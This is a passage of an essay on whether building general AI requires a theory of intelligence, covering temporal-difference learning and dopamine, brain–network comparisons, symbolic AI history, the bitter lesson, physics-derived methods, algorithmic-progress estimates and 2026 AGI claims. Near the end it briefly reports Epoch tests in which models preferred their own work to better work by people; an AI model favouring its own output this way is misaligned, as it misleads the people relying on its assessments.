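Some recordings from brains made sense only once researchers had an algorithm to compare them with. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns to predict how much reward is on the way. At each moment it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the program predicts, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The program raises its earlier prediction if δ is positive, which means things are going better than predicted, and lowers it if δ is negative.

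Suppose a light comes on at random times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. If we ignore the discount factor γ, a program that has learned this has an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 when the light appears, because it could not foresee the light. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

| Event | Error δ | Dopamine neurons in monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Juice with no warning | +1 | Burst of activity |
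| Light that predicts juice | +1 | Burst of activity |
| Juice after the light | 0 | Little change |
| No juice after the light | −1 | Drop in activity |

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the responses in the last column, which Schultz had recorded, match the equation's error term. The equation explains why neurons that respond to juice stop responding once the monkey expects it. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning. They artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons just as a fully expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored.

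Dopamine signals match temporal-difference learning only imperfectly. Dopamine neurons also respond to movement and novelty, and in 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that the signals in mice better fit a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to its likely causes. Sutton and Barto also drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn, so engineers did not reach the algorithm independently of biology. Temporal-difference learning is still perhaps the clearest case of one learning principle in both brains and machines, although it covers only learning from rewards.

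### Ganguli's case for one science of intelligence

The physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli wants many more results of this kind. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) proposes a single science that would explain how intelligence arises in both brains and artificial networks, using the mathematics physicists developed for systems with many interacting parts. He hopes for a series of increasingly simple approximations to a network, each accurate enough for some purpose. He doesn't think understanding a network requires following every parameter, much as Richard Feynman suggested that people understand a physical system when they can say something about how it will behave without solving its equations.

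His practical argument is that brains still do some things far more efficiently than AI systems. Developers train a large language model on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the hundred million or so that a person hears or reads. A person would need about 240,000 years to read the model's training text. A brain runs on 20 watts, while training a large model can take tens of megawatts, about a million times as much.

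The comparison of power is easier to correct, because power is the rate of energy use and a brain takes much longer to train. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. A training run at 20 megawatts for 90 days uses 43,200 megawatt-hours, or about 12,000 times as much. But developers can copy a trained model, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning, so training a model that did the work of 12,000 people would use about as much energy as training their brains. These figures exclude the energy used to run the trained model and the energy used by the rest of a person's body.

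Even so, a factor of thousands needs an explanation, and Ganguli offers one. Digital chips make every step fast and reliable, and under the laws of thermodynamics both speed and reliability take energy. In brains, individual steps are slow and often fail, but the overall result is good enough. Ganguli suggests building computers on the same principle, which would need a new theory of how to compute reliably with unreliable parts.

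Comparing word counts leaves out most of what a person learns from. By a common estimate, the eyes send the brain about ten million bits a second. Over 18 years of 12-hour days, that is roughly 350 terabytes, about six times as much as ten trillion words of text. Ganguli acknowledges that people also learn from seeing and acting, but doubts that watching more scenes could enable anyone to discover quantum mechanics. People who are blind from birth also learn language and mathematics, so sight cannot explain the whole difference. The comparison also leaves out how much more a language model learns, including dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows. Nobody knows how many words it would need to learn only what one person knows.

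Evolution also gave people a head start. A new network begins with random parameters, so its training has to do some of the work that natural selection did for the brain over hundreds of millions of years. One way to measure that head start is by the size of the genome, which has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Most of that has nothing to do specifically with the brain. Ganguli puts the number of connections in the brain at a hundred trillion, so the genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 connections, which is too little to contain much detailed knowledge. It can contain a plan for the brain's layout, some learning rules and some preferences about what to pay attention to.

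So the hundred-thousand-fold gap does not measure how much better the brain's way of learning is. The size of the genome is a better argument for Ganguli's programme, because it implies that a fairly compact starting point, in a suitable body and society, is enough to learn from a hundred million words. The genome holds 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. But 750 megabytes is also the length of more than a thousand long books, so the genome might be closer to Cosmides and Tooby's Swiss army knife than to a few principles.

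Ganguli thinks teaching is part of the answer. No child could learn to speak by hearing random sentences from the internet and guessing the next word. Children choose what to try next, and adults present things to them in a sensible order. Developers could test this idea by changing how they train networks, without waiting for a complete theory.

### Do brains and networks represent the world alike?

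If evolution and engineers have reached the same solutions separately, there may be common principles for a theory to describe. The oldest evidence is from vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found around 1960 that many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program trained to describe natural photographs with as few active units as possible develops very similar edge detectors. The first layers of most image networks develop them too. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues studied networks that had not been trained to imitate a brain, and found that the better a network recognised objects, the better its internal activity predicted that of neurons in a higher visual area of monkeys.

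Comparing a network with a brain can mislead if the method is flexible enough. Researchers usually look for the weighted combination of a network's units that best predicts each neuron's activity. With thousands of units to combine, a network quite different from the brain can still fit well. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that language models predict activity in the brain's language areas, but that some models predict a fair amount of it even before training. An untrained network's fit can't come from learned concepts it shares with people, because it hasn't learned any. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so they don't develop their concepts independently of people.

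Research on grid cells shows the risk of choosing only the examples that fit. These neurons help mammals navigate, and each is active at points that form a regular triangular pattern across the ground. In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to keep track of their position develop similar units. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues then trained more than 11,000 such networks and reported in 2022 that most learned the task without grid-like units. These units appeared reliably only when the researchers made particular choices about how the network's output should represent position, and those choices were hard to justify except by the fact that they produced the pattern.

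Trained networks also differ clearly from people. Ganguli points to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a completely wrong answer. Image networks also confidently label as cats a vast number of images that look like random noise to people. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People said "cat", and standard networks tended to answer "elephant". Both usually name ordinary photographs correctly, so a test on ordinary photographs would have missed the difference. Claude shows a milder difference when it adds 36 and 59, reaching the expected answer by an unfamiliar procedure.

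The similarities between trained networks and brains are therefore most convincing in the first stages of vision, where Marr expected a clean theory and the statistics of natural images seem to allow few good solutions. The evidence is weaker for the abilities that people usually mean by general intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, because neuroscientists have no recordings of a person planning that are nearly as detailed as the graph of a model choosing the word "rabbit".

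## How artificial intelligence has advanced in practice

The founders of AI mostly planned to describe thinking before programming it. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They based the proposal on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought a group of ten could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem, such as using language or forming abstractions.

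### Programs based on a theory of thought

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had already written a program called the Logic Theorist by the time the Dartmouth workshop met in 1956. They theorized that people think by rearranging symbols according to rules, using rules of thumb to avoid hopeless attempts. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

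McCarthy wanted to treat common sense in the same way. In the late 1950s he described a program that would store facts as sentences in formal logic and deduce what to do. From the facts that he was at his desk, his car was at home and he wanted to be at the airport, it would deduce that he should walk to the car and then drive.

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. Logic alone does not imply that things stay the same after an action, so a programmer has to state, for example, that driving a car leaves the colour of the house unchanged. With 50 actions and 100 facts, that could take up to 5,000 statements. Logicians later reduced this to about one rule per fact, but everyday rules also have exceptions. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott tested the leading logics for handling exceptions on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it.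 The logics could not rule out that the gun had somehow become unloaded during the wait.

Programs based on logic worked better on narrow subjects. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s with several hundred rules, recommended treatments for serious infections. Specialists who did not know which answers came from the program rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. In 1996 a theorem-proving program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, after running for about eight days.

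Cyc was the biggest attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 on the theory that intelligence is mostly a matter of knowing millions of ordinary facts, rather than following simple laws. He thought a program that knew enough of these facts could learn the rest by reading. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc's staff had entered tens of millions of facts and rules. Some organisations found uses for it, but it never learned mainly by reading. A general theorem prover was much too slow with so many facts, so the staff wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

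These projects had theories of what a thinker knows and how it reasons from that knowledge, but very little theory of how it acquires knowledge. Their record counts against those theories more than against having a theory at all. Still, a field that puts theory first can spend decades on the wrong one, because its researchers can't easily tell whether another thousand rules will make the system work.

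### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more compute had outperformed methods based on people's knowledge of a subject. In chess, searching through enormous numbers of moves worked better than trying to capture how grandmasters think. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and vision. In his view, building in human knowledge helps at first, which is why researchers keep doing it, but later holds back progress.

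Suppose a program's hand-built knowledge is worth a fivefold increase in compute, but the program cannot use additional compute. If the price of compute halves every two years, a general method catches up in less than five years. After ten years, the same money buys the general method 32 times as much compute.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that researchers still supplied human knowledge, but in different places. People designed the image networks that Sutton admired to treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right, because they knew this would help. People also chose and labelled the training examples.

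Bennett accepts that scale will eventually work but objects that the argument depends entirely on the word "eventually", since today's networks need so much data and energy. He also points out that the winning methods suited the available hardware. Training a network splits easily into many calculations that can run at once, and graphics chips made for video games handle such work well, whereas search programs tend to work one step at a time. If chips had developed differently, researchers might have drawn a somewhat different lesson.

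Sutton himself is not sure that language models are a good example. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they depend on what people have written, and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" criticises theories of particular subjects, such as how to play chess, though people often quote it as an argument against theory in general. Sutton has spent most of his career on the theory of learning from rewards. His argument counts against trying to work out the contents of a mind and program them in by hand, but it is compatible with a theory of how a mind could acquire them.

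### What researchers expected of next-word prediction

In 2015 Blaise Agüera y Arcas's team at Google was working on next-word suggestions for phone keyboards. He told the Poggio Lab that he had not expected this kind of prediction to produce general intelligence and knew nobody at the time who claimed it would. He and almost everyone else expected to need a special ingredient, which he now jokingly calls "pixie dust". He changed his mind in 2021 after talking to LaMDA, an early Google chatbot that could write short functions and explain why a joke was funny.

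He also sees nothing magical in the transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 on which nearly all large language models are based. In his view, other very large networks behave much the same way, though less efficiently, so progress has been mostly a matter of scale.

One person's memory of what colleagues believed is weak evidence, and some theorists had come close to the idea. Hutter set up his prize for compressing text in 2006 because he thought good prediction was central to intelligence. Agüera y Arcas also says that the idea of the brain as a predictor goes back at least to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, and that he thought it was formally correct. But it seemed implausible that brute force could make it work. Hutter's theory included no estimate of how much text or compute a useful predictor would need, so it could not have shown whether brute force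 would be enough.

By Hamming's standard, there was already an attack on general intelligence in 2015, but the people using it every day did not recognise it. This weakens the argument that AGI is out of reach because nobody knows how to begin. It also illustrates a drawback of lacking a theory, since a good theory of learning might have shown them what they had.

### Methods that came from physics

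Some important methods did start from theory. Ganguli describes several that physicists developed or inspired, beginning with John Hopfield's model of memory from 1982.

Hopfield borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which each atom has a spin that points up or down and affects the others. His network's units likewise have values of +1 or −1, and the network has an energy

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j

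where s_i and s_j are the values of two units, w_ij is the strength of the connection between them, and the sum covers every pair. To store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), set each connection to the product of the two values it joins. All six pairs then contribute −1, so the pattern's energy is −6. If someone shows the network a damaged version, (−1, +1, −1, −1), the energy is 0. The other three units all push the first one towards +1, it flips, and the network has recovered the memory.

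Hopfield proved that his network always settles into a stable state if its connections are symmetric and its units update one at a time, because no update can raise the energy. In simulations, he found that it could store about 0.15 patterns per unit. In 1985 other physicists used mathematics developed for disordered magnets to calculate a limit of about 0.138, or about 138 random patterns in a network of 1,000 units.

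Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley then added chance, using Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the probability of a physical state:

P(state) ∝ e^(−E/T)

At a temperature T of 1, a state whose energy is lower by 2 is about 7.4 times as likely. The learning rule of the "Boltzmann machine" follows from this relationship between energy and probability. The rule strengthens a connection if its two units are in the same state more often when the network is given data than when it runs freely. The method was elegant but very slow, because the network had to run freely for a long time before each small change.

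In 2002 Hinton tried stopping after a very short run. The theory did not justify this shortcut, but it worked well enough for his group to train networks with several layers in 2006, which helped revive interest in deep networks. Within a few years, researchers with graphics chips and more labelled data found that they could train deep networks directly, without the Boltzmann method. The original idea came from physics, but researchers learned by trial how to make it practical and later how to do without it. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Ganguli also notes that the transformer is closely related to a modified Hopfield network, but researchers found the connection only after engineers had built the transformer.

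Image generators are a better case for theory. Many use diffusion, a method that Ganguli and three colleagues introduced in 2015. In nature, order tends to turn into disorder, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. The method does this to a picture by adding a little random noise at a time until nothing else is left, and trains a network to undo each step. After some number of steps, a pixel that started at x₀ has the value

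x = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε

where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 towards 0. Suppose x₀ is 0.8, a is 0.25 and the noise happens to be 1. The pixel becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 1 = 1.266. A network that correctly guesses the noise can subtract 0.866, divide by 0.5 and get 0.8 back. The mathematics also guarantees that if each step is small enough, undoing it is a simple kind of correction, which a network can learn.

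The first diffusion models, published in 2015 and based on ideas from statistical physics, produced poor images. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models", a 2020 paper from Berkeley, reported much better ones, partly because it dropped a weighting that the theory required in the loss. A network trained with the theory's own loss had an FID of 13.5, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, while one trained with the simplified loss had an FID of 3.2. Without the theory, researchers probably wouldn't have tried to generate images by training a network to reverse the gradual addition of noise, but they couldn't tell from the theory which version of the loss would work best.

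Physicists have also explained some successes afterwards. Engineers once worried that training would get stuck in a valley where the loss was far above its lowest value. At the bottom of a valley, the loss rises in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of this would be one in four for two parameters and about one in a million for 20. With billions of parameters, there is nearly always a way down unless the loss is already near its lowest value. This explanation was useful, but it came after people were already training large networks.

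None of these ideas is a theory of intelligence, but Hopfield's theory of memory and the diffusion researchers' theory of noise both led to methods that trial and error might have taken much longer to find.

### How much progress came from better methods

Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding methods that get more from the same amount. Researchers call the second kind of improvement algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image network of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, while chips improved about 11-fold.

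Language models are harder to compare because tests soon become too easy. To get round this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each built with one set of methods, gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

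The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for a little over half of that. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to using about 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to an independent estimate of 4.1. But the split is very uncertain, because results from the three LLaMA families ranged from no improvement in methods to a 50-fold improvement each year. At fixed compute, that means gains of about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

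The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the proportion saved by the most important method varies with scale. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the sources of that gain by changing one part of a small model at a time. Most changes saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than their individual savings implied.

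The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder, and extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gave 352-fold. They could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Since the gains multiply, the fair way to divide them is by their logarithms, which makes the transformer responsible for 72%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had put its share of a similar total at only about 20%, using published results rather than new experiments. The 72% figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters.

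Neither estimate covers data in much detail. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they did not count the switch to transformers, the biggest change in design. They also doubt that data quality matters as much for large models, and think newer designs are valuable mainly because they let developers use far more compute without training breaking down.

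Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which is less than about 170 times the compute used for Chinchilla in 2022.

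Kaplan's figures also show how much a model's capability can change after pre-training. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan attributes the differences to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A theory that predicted only pre-training loss, even perfectly, would not have predicted these differences.

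### How many of the gains came from theory

The table compares the measurements with the history of each improvement. The first three rows use estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for 2023 levels of compute. The estimate in the last row, by Patel and Han, is for much smaller models, so it should not be multiplied with the others.

| Change | Estimated saving in compute | How researchers found it |
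|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | Trial, while trying to improve translation |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Formulas fitted to hundreds of training runs |
| Smaller changes to the network and its training | 2.6-fold in total | Mostly trial, with some theory |
| Better training data, 2019–2025 | 12-fold | Mostly trial |

The transformer's designers wanted a translation network that could process all the words of a sentence at once, which made training much faster on parallel chips. They had good engineering reasons but no theory that predicted a 352-fold saving. The design of the LSTM, which the transformer replaced, drew more on theory. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter analysed why earlier networks failed to retain information from the beginning of a long text. A training signal that shrinks to 90% of its size at each step is down to about 0.003% after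 100 steps, so the network cannot learn from anything that far back. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM so that the signal could pass through without shrinking.

Researchers offer little explanation for some of the smaller changes. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's designers, tested several new functions for its units, including one that many language models now use. He offered no explanation for their success, which he attributed to "divine benevolence". Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, was published with a proof that it would converge. Other researchers found an error in the proof in 2018, but developers kept using Adam.

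Most of the measured gain came from trial and error, and almost none came from a theory of intelligence. But like Project Hindsight, this count leaves out older mathematics that everyone uses, such as Shannon's information theory, which defines the loss, and theorems from the 1990s about how to adjust a policy when the only feedback is a reward.

The findings also suggest that a theory would be worth having even if it only told developers which ideas improve with scale. An idea whose advantage grows with compute may look useless in a small test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that saves only about 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Developers may already have discarded ideas like this.

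### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an "AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there".

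Both men have a commercial interest in their claims, which is a reason for caution but does not make them wrong. A bigger problem is that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, and concluded that none of them is generally accepted.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive worlds with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

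A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too, so the higher score seems a fairer measure of what Astra can work out. But if remembering is part of intelligence, it matters that the model needed help with it. Bennett argues that it makes no sense to rate software separately from whatever runs it, and here the software around the model changed the score by 37 points. The organisers warn that a perfect score would not prove a system is an AGI.

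AI systems have been much less impressive at actual work. Hong and colleagues mention that when a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own job in February 2026, the AI system failed every task. By November, Hong reports, two Claude models had matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though no model met the standard for staff on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ widely in how well they do useful work. But these tasks come from one organisation, and its standard for staff may be higher than "capable people" implies.

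Abilities also vary by subject. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

More testing will not settle the argument by itself, because the result depends on how AGI is defined. Suppose a system does 70 out of 100 kinds of office work as well as a capable person. It is an AGI if the definition requires most of them, but not if it requires all of them. If the definition is about learning, what matters is how quickly the system could pick up the other 30. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and argues that people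 lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. As a warning, she cites a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language, so its correct answers were not evidence that it could do arithmetic.

Whether building an AGI requires a theory of intelligence depends partly on how AGI is defined. If Huang and Brockman are right, engineers have already built one without such a theory. Under a stricter definition, a theory may still be necessary, but people who hold this view should say which ability they expect trial and error never to produce.

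### AI as a theorist

One answer might be the ability to produce new theories. AI systems are clearly good at proof. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and AGI Society notes that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. Formal logic did little to give AI common sense, but it is very good for checking a neural network's work. Mowshowitz says that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

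In these cases people had already stated the problem. Ganguli thinks that only humans can still discover ideas such as general relativity and quantum mechanics, which are far from anything in past experience. Solving a stated problem does differ from discovering such ideas, but people sometimes have to invent concepts to solve hard problems. For centuries mathematicians looked for a general formula for equations of the fifth degree. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that there isn't one. A few years later Évariste Galois explained which equations do have a formula, by studying the ways of swapping an equation's solutions. His idea grew into group theory, which physicists now use to classify particles.

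Checking that an AI proof is correct does not show whether it is like Abel's or like Galois's. A better sign would be whether mathematicians use the proof's definitions on other problems. That usually takes years, so the proofs of 2026 are too recent to judge.

Relativity is a harder case. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had the equations for how lengths and times change with motion, and he attributed these changes to an invisible medium, the ether. In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same equations by dropping the assumption that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. The two versions made the same predictions, so rewarding a program only for correct predictions would not have led it to favor Einstein's. The advantage of Einstein's version became clear when he used it to build a theory of gravity.

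Developers can reward a model for a proof that passes a checker, but they have no similar way to check whether a concept is good. In Epoch's tests on research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. These results suggest that the lack of a checker matters, because choosing a concept requires the kind of judgement in which the models were weak. The systems have improved so quickly, however, that the finding may not hold for long.

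A theory of intelligence involves two kinds of problem. Some are well-defined questions, such as why sharpness rises during training, which an AI system might answer soon. Others still require finding the right concept, such as what to measure as intelligence. People could reasonably work on the concepts and leave the proofs to machines, though this division of labour may not last.

AI may also speed up trial and error more than it speeds up theory. Patel and Han cite the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training data by testing one dataset after another. This work needs no new concepts, and each test ends with a score.
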